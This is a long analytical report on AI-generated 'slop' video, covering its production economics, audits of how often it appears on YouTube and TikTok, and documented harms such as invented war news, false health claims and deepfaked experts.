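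The new Shorts threshold will also affect people who work slowly. In the Cartoon Brew article *YouTube’s New 90-Day Monetization Rule Will Push Animators Away From Shorts*, the animator Jeff Bruno points out that a channel in the program has been paid even if it had only a million views in 90 days. From February, one with 9.9 million will get nothing from the pool. Animators can't easily respond by making more videos, as someone with a keyword-to-video pipeline can.

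### Why failures hardly matter

A spammer can make a profit even if most of their videos fail. Suppose a successful Short gets 100,000 views, the rest get none, and a thousand views earn 10 cents. Each success then earns $10, and the spammer breaks even when the share of videos that succeed, multiplied by $10, equals the cost of one video.

The break-even success rate, p, is 0.6% for stock-clip videos, or one success in 167. It is 4% with AI-made images and 45% with Veo 3.1 Lite. Videos made with Veo 3.1 Standard lose money even if every one succeeds, because each costs more than a success earns.

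A maker who can't predict which video will succeed therefore has a reason to keep posting as long as the next one has a better than 1 in 167 chance of success. Each failed video costs the maker a few cents, but that figure leaves out the time viewers spend scrolling past it and the platform's cost of storing it.

Checking a video costs much more than making it. At $15 an hour, one minute of a person's attention costs 25 cents, about four times as much as making the stock-clip video. Ten minutes spent correcting the script and replacing irrelevant clips would raise the cost from six cents to $2.56, and the break-even success rate from 0.6% to 26%. A maker would recover that only if the checking made the video far more popular, and getting the date of the Rubicon crossing right probably won't do that for a short video about Rome. The software doesn't check facts, and advertising revenue gives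 its users little reason to check them.

Low production costs don't guarantee lasting profits, because competitors can also see that the videos make money. Davis told Roytburg that his worst career mistake was posting a promotional video that showed how he made his sleep documentaries. Within days, he said, scores of copycats were posting similar documentaries. He expects individuals to have until about 2027 before large media companies take over. As an example, he described a World War II channel that posted every other day until a company noticed the subject and began uploading three videos a day. He said such videos cost about $110 each.

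### Ways to earn

Advertising is the most visible source of income. YouTube pools ad revenue from Shorts and divides it by views, and creators keep 45% of their allocation. They keep 55% of ad revenue from long videos. The same percentages apply to Premium subscription revenue.

Reward programmes pay for reaching a target instead. For channels below the new Shorts threshold, YouTube promises bonuses for selling products, securing brand deals and starting trends, and says details will follow. Channels can also sell memberships at a lower threshold of 500 subscribers, three recent uploads, and either 3,000 hours of viewing or 3 million Shorts views.

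Affiliate links don't depend on the Partner Program, because the seller of the product pays the commission. *A Preliminary Exploration of YouTubers' Use of Generative-AI in Content Creation* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 68 English-language videos from 2023 that demonstrated AI tools. Marketing, which included affiliate sales and other ways to make money from AI content, accounted for 19.4% of them, and education for 7.5%. One video showed how to make a product review with ChatGPT and the video generator Pictory and earn commission from Amazon. The percentages don't show how many viewers went on to use what they were taught.

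Some people sell the channel itself. Davis has built and sold faceless AI channels with between 400,000 and just over a million subscribers. He sold his first channel to a brand, which turned it into a marketing feed. He said such purchases rarely pay off for the buyer. The seller gets money at once, while the buyer takes on the risk that the audience loses interest or YouTube stops paying.

Davis offers a course for people who want extra income. A course seller gets paid whether or not the students' videos find an audience, which shifts still more of the risk to the students. The seller also has an interest in publicizing large earnings.

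### Whose earnings are documented?

Davis's figure is the best supported here, although nobody has published an audit of it. Roytburg's magazine, *Fortune*, reviewed screenshots of Davis's analytics and recent records from AdSense, the Google service that pays YouTube's creators. The $700,000 is gross revenue. Davis put his monthly costs at about $6,500, mostly for small salaried teams, which leaves a margin of 85 to 89%. Because those teams also work on the channels, the two hours a day in the headline cover only Davis's own work.

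Garilao told MPR News that his best month, May 2025, brought in $9,000, more than he would expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job after graduating. The figure is his own account, and it doesn't show how much he makes in a typical month.

The video-editing company Kapwing estimated that channels posting only AI slop together earn $117 million a year. Estimates like this are weaker evidence because they rely on public view counts, which don't show which views earned money or at what rate.

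Neither of the two earners used MoneyPrinterTurbo or related tools. Davis has a private program and paid staff, while Garilao makes up his own jokes and dialogue, then uses ChatGPT for the characters and the video generator KlingAI for the movement. Reporters also look for people who succeeded, and users who earned nothing and gave up would leave no payment records to review. YouTube could supply average earnings, but when it announced the new thresholds it didn't disclose how they would affect typical earnings, according to NewscastStudio's *YouTube tightens Partner Program requirements, raises bar for Shorts monetization* (2026).

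The costs are well established, and at least one person has made a lot of money from automated video, but how much a typical user of the free tools earns is unknown. My six-cent video could look like a good investment and still never appear on a channel that earns money.

### Uses that don't depend on advertising

The low price matters to teachers, charities and small businesses because their videos can be useful without earning money from views. A teacher whose video helps 25 pupils has succeeded, although 25 views would earn at most a few cents. They also have a reason to check their videos, since their pupils or customers know who made them.

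Translation is especially cheap. Google charges under four cents a minute for live speech translation, so putting a five-minute talk about vaccination into ten languages would cost $1.84. A speaker of each language should still check the result, and the checking would cost far more than the translation. Subtitles help deaf viewers and people who watch without sound, and people who can't record their speech can narrate a video with a synthetic voice.

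Few researchers who want to explain their work have the time or skill to make videos. Cristobal, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a system for them in *PaperTok*. It works much like a keyword-to-video pipeline, but starts from an academic paper and pauses for a person to make decisions.

The team first interviewed eight science communicators and content creators, who wanted a strong opening, a complete story and signs that a real person was behind the video. PaperTok therefore offers four openings, each with a matching eight-scene script. The researcher chooses and edits a script, adjusts the voice, and can regenerate the pictures for any scene. A final screen shows the paper's first page and names its authors and the video's maker. The video lasts about 45 seconds.

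Eighteen researchers, mostly doctoral students, each made a video from one of their own papers. This took about 20 minutes on average, or $5 of labour at $15 an hour. The system used the older Veo 2, for which Google charges 35 cents a second, so generating the footage would add about $16 before any retries.

To test how the videos came across, Cristobal and colleagues asked these researchers and 100 people recruited online to compare three videos about the same paper. One came from PaperTok. SciSpace made another, which mostly showed figures from the paper, and PDFtoBrainrot made the third, which put a slang-filled summary over video-game footage. Viewers rated each on a scale from 1 to 5:

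| | PaperTok | SciSpace | PDFtoBrainrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 3.91 | 2.94 | 2.92 |
| Entertaining | 3.48 | 2.44 | 2.81 |

PaperTok scored 4.09 for informativeness, about the same as SciSpace and significantly above PDFtoBrainrot. Viewers were lukewarm about sharing its videos, but its score of 3.05 was the highest of the three.

The rivals were easy to beat on entertainment, and the comparison included no professionally made video. The ratings measure how informative and accurate a video seemed, not what viewers learned. All the papers in the comparison came from research on how people use computers, and nobody posted the videos to see whether they would attract an audience.

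The researchers' own reactions are better evidence of accuracy, because they knew the papers. Sixteen of the 18 used a generated script unchanged, and they most often gave accuracy as the reason for their choice. One picked a duller opening because the other scripts weren't entirely correct. Half felt the video oversimplified their work, though they generally accepted this in such a short video.

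The researchers had more trouble with the pictures. Most got one or two clips with invented or irrelevant details, such as glittery butterflies in a scene about classrooms for pupils of mixed abilities. One said they would be ashamed to show the video to their research participants because nonsense text kept appearing however often they regenerated the clips.

Learning that AI had made the videos reduced trust for 36 of the 100 viewers recruited online and 12 of the 18 researchers, though with so few researchers, the difference could be due to chance. Several researchers didn't want the credit screen to say they had "created" the video. One, who felt "more like an approver", preferred "Compiled by", and another removed their name.

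## How much of this content do people see?

Only the platforms could work out what share of people's viewing is AI-made video, and they don't publish that figure. Outsiders have counted such videos in places they can reach, mostly new accounts' feeds, search results, hashtag pages and lists of trending channels. Their results range from about 1% to 97%, depending largely on where they looked. None of the counts identifies the software used to make a video, so they can't show how much comes from MoneyPrinterTurbo and similar tools.

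### The first 500 videos on a new account

The best-known figures come from Kapwing, which sells online video-editing tools and benefits from the publicity that striking numbers bring. For its November 2025 *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing's staff opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts. They counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 "brainrot" videos (33%).

Kapwing defines AI slop as "careless, low-quality content" generated with automated software and distributed to gain views and subscriptions or to influence political opinion. Brainrot is compulsive, nonsensical video, often but not always made with AI. The two categories can overlap, so adding their percentages could count some videos twice.

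It's unclear what the 104 videos were. The report's results call them AI-generated, but Kapwing's later report on TikTok calls the same 104 "AI brainrot", a label that wouldn't fit a well-made AI video.

That later report, Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, repeats the experiment on TikTok with data from May 2026. It counted 294 of the first 500 videos on a new account as slop (59%), including the first. One of its headings gives the figure as "one in three", which contradicts the count. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, relays the comparison with YouTube. But the two tests were seven months apart and used one account on each platform, so the gap could partly reflect the growth of AI video in between. The TikTok count also included low-quality clip compilations with an obviously AI-written script and AI voice, and the YouTube report doesn't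 specify how it treated those.

If a poll found 104 cases in a random sample of 500 people, its margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points. That calculation assumes independent draws, but videos in a feed aren't independent, because the platform chooses later ones partly from how the user reacted to earlier ones. For example, none of the first 16 Shorts in Kapwing's YouTube test was slop or brainrot. If each Short had independently had a one-in-three chance of being brainrot, 16 in a row without any would happen about once in 600 tries.

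The 500 Shorts are not independent of one another, so they carry less information than 500 independent videos would. For illustration, if the feed served videos in batches of ten and videos in the same batch had a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction would divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The sample would then be equivalent to 135 independent Shorts, and the margin of error would grow to almost 7 points.

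Even the wider margin covers only that account. An account in another country might get half as much slop or twice as much, and a test with one account can't show which. It also can't show what people see after a year of use, when the platform's recommendations are tailored to their tastes.

### Trending channels and their 63 billion views

For the other half of the YouTube study, Kapwing checked the top 100 trending channels in every country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that posted only AI slop. Together these channels had 63 billion views, and the estimate of $117 million a year is for them. Those worldwide totals spread through news coverage, while Kapwing's own page instead breaks the results down by country and channel.

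The 278 channels are about 1.9% of the total, but their share varies by country. Pakistan had 20 among its top 100, Egypt 14, South Korea 11, the United States nine and Spain eight. The most viewed, India's Bandar Apna Dost, features a realistic monkey in human situations. It had 2.07 billion views, while the network of over two dozen deceptive news channels in DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) had nearly 2 billion combined.

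A trending list contains only successful channels, so the 1.9% is weak evidence about YouTube's channels in general. The figure also leaves out channels that mix AI slop with other videos. YouTube has since removed some of the channels on Kapwing's list.

The $117 million revenue figure is less reliable than the view count. Kapwing took it from Social Blade, a statistics site that estimates income from a year's views and an average rate. The 63 billion views accumulated over the channels' lifetimes, so dividing revenue by views, which gives $1.86 per thousand, doesn't show what the channels actually earned per view.

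The division still gives a minimum rate. A channel can't have had more views in the past year than in its whole life, so the estimate implies an average of at least $1.86 per thousand views. That is nearly twice what Adavia Davis's network earned, and at least 13 times the rough rate of 3 to 14 cents for Shorts. Kapwing doesn't separate Shorts from long videos, and the true figure depends on that mix, which only YouTube and the channels know. If all 63 billion views had been of Shorts, within one year, and on channels that qualified for payment, they would have earned $8.8 million at 14 cents per thousand.

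### Search results and hashtag pages

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics studied search results rather than feeds, because a user who watches AI videos will be shown more of them. In June 2025 they searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland and examined the top 30 results for each. The hashtags covered Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, history and health, in English and in translation. Two people independently judged the pictures in each post without seeing its labels or hashtags, then discussed any disagreements.

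On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (25%) contained AI images on 16 June, and 161 of 690 (23%) did ten days later. These counts include videos that appeared in more than one search. Instagram had a much lower share. The report's text gives 4.9%, but the counts for the three countries add up to 19 of 690, or 2.8%.

The share of TikTok results containing AI images varied widely by subject. It was 18 to 40% for history, depending on the country and date, but only 3 to 17% for health. In one round, over half of the results for the Polish word for "pope" contained AI images. In Spain, neither the English nor the Spanish hashtag for the pope returned any, possibly because *papa* also means "dad" and brought up videos about fatherhood.

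Stanusch and colleagues chose their hashtags partly because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, so the 25% can't be applied to TikTok as a whole. It does show that someone who looked up an ordinary subject in mid-2025, without asking for AI content, could get a lot of it.

Kapwing's TikTok report covers more subjects. Its staff examined 10,742 videos on the pages of popular hashtags in 20 categories. These are the four highest and three lowest shares:

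| TikTok category, May 2026 | AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

In 11 of the 20 categories, slop made up no more than a tenth of the videos. The share probably depends on how much the pictures matter. Keyword-to-video pipelines produce narration over loosely matched pictures, which is enough to explain a historical event or a vitamin, but a fashion video normally needs a person wearing the clothes.

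The health figure rose from at most 17% in the first audit to 33.8% in the second, but this is weak evidence of growth because Kapwing used different hashtags and a definition that covers some videos without AI pictures.

### What children get

The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children (*How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, reprinted in The Star, 2026). Over several weeks, its reporters played videos from popular children's channels, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They checked the videos by eye and with an AI detector.

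The figure people quote from this review, "more than 40%", comes from a single 15-minute session after a CoComelon video of *Wheels on the Bus*. At 15 to 30 seconds each, only 30 to 60 Shorts fit in that time. A share for all 1,000 videos would have been much more useful, but the article doesn't give one.

Kapwing's figure for children on TikTok, 57.4%, comes from a larger sample (1,147 of 2,000 videos), but it depends on which hashtags Kapwing selected. Under #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop, compared with about one in ten under #babytok. Hashtag pages are also an odd measure of what toddlers watch, since toddlers don't search by hashtag. They are more likely to reach these videos by scrolling. The mother of a two-year-old told the Times that her daughter, who watched nursery rhymes on her account, had worked out how to scroll through Shorts.

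### How many carry a label

The newest audit covers four platforms. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with new accounts. They used 15 keywords connected with risks to society, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five about AI itself. The table shows how many posts carried an AI label, whether the creator or the platform had added it:

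| Platform | Risk keywords | AI keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% |
| X | 1% | 18% |

A low number in this table can mean that a platform has little AI content or that it labels little of it. To separate the two, the researchers examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among the 400 from risk keywords, they found 43 deepfakes, or 11%. They used the term broadly, for generated or altered pictures that a viewer could take for real footage. Only 14 of the 43, a third, had a label. With so few cases, the true labeling rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half.

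A deepfake in this sense is different from slop. One carefully made fake of a politician would count as a deepfake, but a video of a cartoon elephant teaching the alphabet wouldn't, however many copies its maker posted.

Labelling appears to have improved since 2025, although the samples differ too much for a firm comparison. In the earlier audit by Stanusch and colleagues, 58% of the AI content on TikTok had no label or other disclosure in the first round, and 41% had none in the second. On Instagram, three of 13 posts had a label. Creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels. By August 2026, creators had added only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had added the rest.

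Both audits are poor at catching stock-clip videos. Stanusch and colleagues largely excluded AI voices, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not count YouTube's labels for synthetic sound. Kapwing's TikTok report would include a stock-clip video if the staff noticed the synthetic voice and thought the video was poor.

### From videos shown to time watched

All these audits count each video once, however long people watch it. Suppose 21% of the videos in a feed are AI-made, and the viewer swipes past each of them after three seconds but watches the others for 15 seconds. AI videos then take up 5% of the viewing time. If the viewer instead watches AI videos twice as long as the others, their share is 35%.

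Audience size varies even more. Rijsbosch and colleagues had view counts for 59 deepfakes. The median was 160,000 views, but the average was 8 million, so a few must have had very large audiences. Missing one of those would change the total number of views far more than missing 20 typical ones.

Production figures don't show how much of this content people see. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised text-to-video services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. Most of the lower figure comes from companies' own announcements, and one service, Grok Imagine, accounts for 3.8 billion. Many of these videos may be rejected attempts that nobody posted, and the estimate doesn't cover videos that a program assembles from stock clips. According to Kapwing, TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025,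 but their share of all videos on TikTok can't be calculated without the total.

Researchers have better estimates for text. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used random samples of webpages and a model that detects wording typical of AI. The paper found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages as of July. Many of the pages were too old for AI to have written them, so the share among recent ones would be higher.

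Researchers have also built systems that draw random samples of YouTube and TikTok videos. Someone could check such a sample for AI scripts, voices and pictures to estimate what share of all uploads contain them. To estimate how much of this content people see, they would have to weight each video by its views.

### Which program made the video?

The audits count videos and channels that look AI-made, but a video's appearance doesn't show which tool made it. For example, someone could have made a Short about the fall of the Roman Republic, with a synthetic voice and footage of tourists at the Colosseum, using MoneyPrinterTurbo, a paid website, or ordinary editing software.

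Stanusch and colleagues come closest to measuring automation. In their TikTok results, what they call "agentic AI accounts" had posted 121 of the 140 different AI videos. An account qualified if its ten most recent posts consisted entirely of AI images. This test would count somebody who made ten such posts by hand and miss a fully automated channel that used only Pexels clips. The researchers also describe a "hybrid" type, which combines stock or found footage and AI images with AI-written, AI-narrated stories. These videos resemble the output of the free tools, but the researchers didn't trace any of them to a particular program.

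Once somebody has processed a video file, it is hard to tell from the file which model made it. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies tested whether software could tell which of six commercial video models had made a clip. It was right 83.9% of the time with the original files, largely because each service packages its files differently. After the researchers recompressed all the clips in the same format, accuracy fell to 45.3%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Recompression also broke the signed provenance metadata that had identified some of the models.

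Similarly, when Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-made files to social media and downloaded them again, most of the original provenance signals were gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still find. Even perfect identification of video models wouldn't help with a video assembled from stock clips.

The platforms hold the most useful data. They receive the original file before converting it, and they can see whether it was uploaded by a person, an automated browser or an official upload interface. Combined with view counts, those records could show how much automated material people watch, though they might not show which program made it. Outside researchers can't get this information. The platforms' research interfaces don't even include AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect them from the public sites.

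The companies that supply the pipelines, such as stock libraries and speech services, also have some of the data. They can count requests and might recognise a tool by the pattern in which its requests arrive, but they can't tell whether the user posted the finished video.

Outsiders could also look for traces of the software, such as MoneyPrinterTurbo's five-second shots, its bundled songs and, in older versions, footage that continues after the narration ends. A researcher could make several hundred videos with the program, measure how often this combination identifies them, and then search a random sample of videos for it. None of the audits described here tried this.

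Such a search would make mistakes in both directions, because users can change the settings and other people use the same songs. If the researcher knows how often each mistake occurs, they can correct for it:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

If the search flags 3% of the sample, catches 60% of the program's videos and wrongly flags 1% of all others, the program's estimated share of the sample is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or 3.4%. But if the false alarm rate were 3%, false alarms would account for every flagged video and the estimate would be zero. To measure that rate accurately, the researcher would have to test the method on many videos known to have been made without the program.

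## What harm does it do?

Automated video can spread false information, help people deceive others for money, take viewers and income from human creators, and waste viewers' attention or make them trust video less. Investigators have found many false and deceptive videos, but they know much less about how the videos affected viewers.

| Harm | Evidence that it happens | Evidence of its effect on people | Main cause |
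|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Strong: many checked examples | Weak: view counts and comments | Falsehood |
| Deception for money | Strong: fake experts, accounts removed | Weak: no count of buyers or losses | Falsehood |
| Displaced creators | Moderate for pictures, weak for video | Weak: testimony and a simulation | Volume |
| Wasted attention, lost trust | Moderate: complaints, experiments with text and paintings | Weak for video, and for children especially | Volume |

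The last column matters because the remedies differ. A false report of a bombing can do damage even in a single video, and removing or correcting that video helps. A thousand accurate but dull alphabet videos contain nothing to correct, so a platform can only show fewer of them or stop paying for them.

Nearly all of the evidence concerns AI-made video in general. None of the investigations below traced a video to MoneyPrinterTurbo or any of the other free tools.

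### Twenty-six channels covering a war

On 2 January 2026, a YouTube channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. In March 2026, Iryna Adam and Eto Buziashvili of the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) identified Expert News as part of a coordinated network of 26 channels in English and Russian.

They linked the channels by shared behaviour. Near-identical videos appeared on different channels, often with the same thumbnail and script. Some videos on a channel called Word Power 360 still carried the branding of another, Top Stories Now. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later restarted together. Several covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched in parallel to Ukraine. The names and profile pictures followed a common pattern, though that alone would prove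 little because many unrelated channels have "news" in their names.

The channels didn't disclose their use of automation, though the signs were sometimes obvious. At least one channel left a chatbot's remarks in its published video descriptions, including suggestions for further edits. Most videos had synthetic narration, five channels used AI-generated newsreaders behind digital desks, and some banners contained garbled text.

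Much of the content was true, which makes the network harder to deal with. The videos summarised real negotiations and unrest, and presented invented events, such as strikes on military sites in the Polish city of Rzeszów, in the same tone. A viewer who checked two or three stories might well have found them accurate.

The figure of nearly two billion views is a lifetime total. DFRLab counted just over 1.8 billion views, more than a billion of them on a single channel, and 1,965,892 subscribers. The oldest account dates from 2007, and the investigators suspect that somebody repurposed the older ones in 2025. If so, the total may include views of whatever those channels posted before. The total also doesn't separate invented stories from accurate ones, so the number of times people watched an invented story is unknown and could be far below 1.8 billion.

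Adam and Buziashvili saw advertisements on the videos but couldn't tell whether the channels received any of the revenue. Of the 26 channels, 23 were still active on 23 March.

The network had precedents. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes partisan channels that reached millions before YouTube suspended most of them. According to New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine*, other channels reported naval clashes between the Philippines and Malaysia, which both navies publicly denied.

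### Invented news about American states

In January 2026 Donald Trump posted two clips falsely claiming that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. They came from a YouTube account, @MeganWright62, that mostly carried AI-generated videos about companies fleeing the state and shops running out of food, according to Tani (2026), in *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, an investigation for the news site Semafor. Similar videos announced that Ford and General Motors were closing plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades.

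For example, a channel called New York Reports published a video claiming that the bank Wells Fargo was leaving California for Florida and taking 16 billion with it. The video combined local news about a branch closing in Iowa with a report that the bank was opening a large office in South Florida. The visuals were mostly stock images, local news clips and footage of customers walking into a bank. The video had nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments when Tani watched it.

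That is close to what a stock-clip pipeline produces, although the narrator of this video seemed to be a real person.

The office of Gavin Newsom, California's governor, says it worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts that YouTube then removed. YouTube removed them through a programme that detects unauthorised use of a person's face, so the figure isn't a count of accounts that published false news. It also comes from the office of a politician whom many of the videos attacked. Tani thought political videos were still a relatively small part of the AI slop on YouTube.

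Money was apparently the motive behind at least one group of channels, though Newsom's staff privately suspected a foreign government. For *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) examined about a dozen channels with two researchers from Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content. The presenters were real people reading formulaic scripts, and seven of the channels used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". One presenter, "Felmon", criticised Trump until May, when his channel stopped posting. A few weeks later he reappeared on the pro-Trump channel New York Reports.

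Tani linked many of these channels to Virelox, a company founded by a recent graduate named Caleb Chan. Virelox offered presenters $26 a video in one casting notice. Chan replied that the company takes no political clients, uses no AI newsreaders or spam bots, employs more than 50 people and has no connection to New York Reports.

YouTube cited spam when it removed the channels that Tani reported in August. After his second article, most of the paid-actor channels also became unavailable, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, though some owners seem to have deleted their own. The Next Web pointed out that the violation YouTube cited, spam and deceptive practices, concerns volume and authenticity, not accuracy. YouTube can use a spam rule to close a channel with 200 false videos, but people who saw them don't learn from the removal that Walmart was staying. The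 rule also may not apply to somebody who posts a single false video. Clips from New York Reports stayed up on TikTok after YouTube removed the channel.

### Did anyone believe it?

A view shows that a video played. The viewer may have believed it, laughed at it or fallen asleep.

Comments are slightly better evidence. The paid-actor network attracted 45 million views and more than 90,000 comments, and the Riddance researchers thought that most of the commenters were real people. A publicly searchable dashboard showed that 80% of one channel's audience was over 55. So the videos reached real, politically engaged people, but they may not have changed anybody's opinion, since viewers who already disliked Newsom may have just enjoyed hearing more of the same.

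An experiment could settle whether these videos change what people believe. Researchers would show the Walmart video to a random half of a group and something unrelated to the other half, then ask everyone a week later whether Walmart was leaving California. Neither DFRLab nor Semafor ran such an experiment, so although it is well established that the videos describe invented events, their effect on belief is still a reasonable guess.

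It is also unclear how much AI adds. Tani notes that opponents of Democrats can already draw on human-made conservative media, and that entrepreneurs were selling political division during the 2016 campaign. AI makes it cheaper to meet a demand that already existed.

### Errors in health and history

In the most careful study of errors, *AI-Generated "Slop" in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) searched YouTube and TikTok in February and March 2025 for ten topics that first-year medical students find hard. They judged 57 of 1,082 videos (5.3%) to be slop, which they defined as mostly AI-made material with little apparent human care for whether it is accurate, fluent or helpful. They looked only for obvious cases, so the true share was probably higher.

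One video said that biochemistry "allows the sun to rise and set". Others made errors a student could easily miss, such as treating "primary" and "secondary" as types of protein when they are levels of a protein's structure. Several faults are what one would expect from a pipeline that never checks its output. A synthetic voice read "ETC", short for electron transport chain, as "et cetera". Another video explained fatty acids over footage of supplement pills, which matched the words but not the subject.

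But Jones and colleagues analysed errors only in the videos they suspected of being AI-made, so they can't say whether those videos were worse than the other thousand. They also didn't test whether students learned anything false. The slop on YouTube got about a tenth as much engagement per day as the average video, but with so few cases the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Human-made videos may also be less reliable than one would hope, even when clinicians make them. epocrates' *Clinician-created health videos often lack solid evidence* (2026) summarises a study of 309 YouTube videos by clinicians about cancer and diabetes, which found very low or no evidence behind 62.5% of the videos' medical claims. The videos with the weakest evidence got about 35% more views than those with the strongest.

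A July 2026 study by Hallam, a digital marketing agency, found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos on TikTok, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. Videos that contain AI content aren't necessarily false, so the 40% isn't an error rate. Some of the examples are still alarming, such as a non-existent doctor who recommends Coca-Cola mixed with onion for pain.

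The evidence on AI-made history videos is limited to examples and plausible criticisms from people who know the subject. Nobody cited here has counted the mistakes in a sample of these videos. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes a two-hour video about medieval peasants, with 2.3 million views, whose narrator got stuck on a long "FEEEE" during a passage about Anne Boleyn. Pete Kelly, who makes history documentaries for YouTube, complained that the AI videos repeat whatever is already on the internet and use inaccurate pictures. In an article from the Zurich research programme DIZH (2025), the scholar Roland Meyer says that video generators have a severe problem with sexist and racist bias, which could carry over into their pictures of the past.

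Around 19 April 2026, short AI-made videos about the 1978 deaths at Jonestown, an American religious group's settlement in Guyana, began to appear on YouTube. Cole Waterman, a crime reporter, had found at least 143 by the end of May, he writes in *Jonestown Tragedy Deluged in AI Slop* (Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple). The group's leader, Jim Jones, is white in some videos and Black in others, and is often wrongly shown with a moustache. In several, guards hunt down people who fled into the jungle, which didn't happen.

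Hardly anyone watched the videos. Most had fewer than a hundred views, often fewer than ten, and none had advertisements. Twenty full viewings of each of the 143 one-minute videos would total about 48 hours. At 40 cents each, the earlier estimate for a video with AI-made images, the whole set would have cost about $57 to make. The videos offend survivors and clutter the search results of anyone researching Jonestown, but too few people watched them to spread misinformation widely.

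### Children's videos

Experts agree that many AI videos for small children are bad, and have little direct evidence of what the videos do to them.

For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026), Mi, Zhang and colleagues collected 605 videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote that carried both AI labels and child-related tags. Three specialists in child education marked each video for 26 possible risks. The most common included distorted bodies, dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety warnings and confused logic. Racial discrimination and other sensitive content were much rarer. The study examined the videos' content without involving children, and the specialists didn't rate any human-made cartoons for comparison.

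YouTube also had low-quality videos before the AI wave. For *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (2026), Woods, McClure and colleagues asked parents of two-year-olds in the American Midwest for links to the last ten videos their child had watched. Of the videos they could rate for educational content, half had none and 16.7% had a lot. Nearly half of all 1,032 videos offered what the researchers call vicarious pleasure, such as watching someone else play with toys or make a mess. Half of the videos dated from before October 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

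The same researchers tested the toddlers' self-control and mental flexibility and found no association between the scores and the content of the videos, which is mildly reassuring. But they tested the children only once, so they could have missed an effect that develops slowly, and probably few of the videos were AI slop.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician and co-author of that study, is nevertheless worried. At the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026) panel, she showed a clip in which an ice cream turns into a baby animal beside its pregnant mother and then explodes. She said toddlers have weak control over their attention, so flashes and surprises hold their gaze without making them think. She also argued that the glut of such videos pushes better ones out of the feed. Research links high-quality educational programmes with better language skills and poor ones with behaviour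 and sleep problems, but the studies are correlational and aren't about AI video.

David Lowenstein, a former executive at the public broadcaster PBS Kids, told the same panel that the important difference is what a programme is designed for, not whether it was made with AI. Good programmes start from a learning goal, and their makers test unfinished versions on children. Slop is designed for an algorithm, and human animators can make it too.

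In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, the New York Times review described earlier, Lajka reports that few studies exist on how short videos affect young children. The review also includes a rare defence from a maker, Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI animal songs full-time. She said that children's television also relies heavily on visual effects. She has a point, but programmes like Mister Rogers' did not contain the errors found in AI videos, such as a horse with two arms and four legs.

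### Selling with a false face

Some videos are made to take money from viewers directly. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* describes a fake professor who talks about menopause and then recommends a probiotic. TikTok admitted that a moderation error had delayed the posts' removal. Some commenters seemed close to buying, and one wrote, "It sounds good to try these but expensive." Such comments are better evidence of deception than view counts, but they don't show that anyone bought the product.

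Similar schemes are common. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found TikTok accounts using AI versions of real doctors, generally without labelling them as AI. Indicator, an investigative site, flagged about 200 accounts that used invented racial insults to win sympathy and sell cheap goods. TikTok has since removed the accounts. None of these investigations gives the number of buyers or the amount they lost, and sellers have no reason to publish those figures.

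MoneyPrinterTurbo can't copy a real person's face on its own, so its output is better suited to deception that takes viewers' time rather than their money. A YouTube channel called True Crime Case Files published about 150 AI-generated accounts of crimes that never happened, one of which got 2 million views. Labeling the videos as fiction would remove most of the harm, but the channel's operator told 404 Media that few people would watch unless he presented the stories as true.

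### What creators lose

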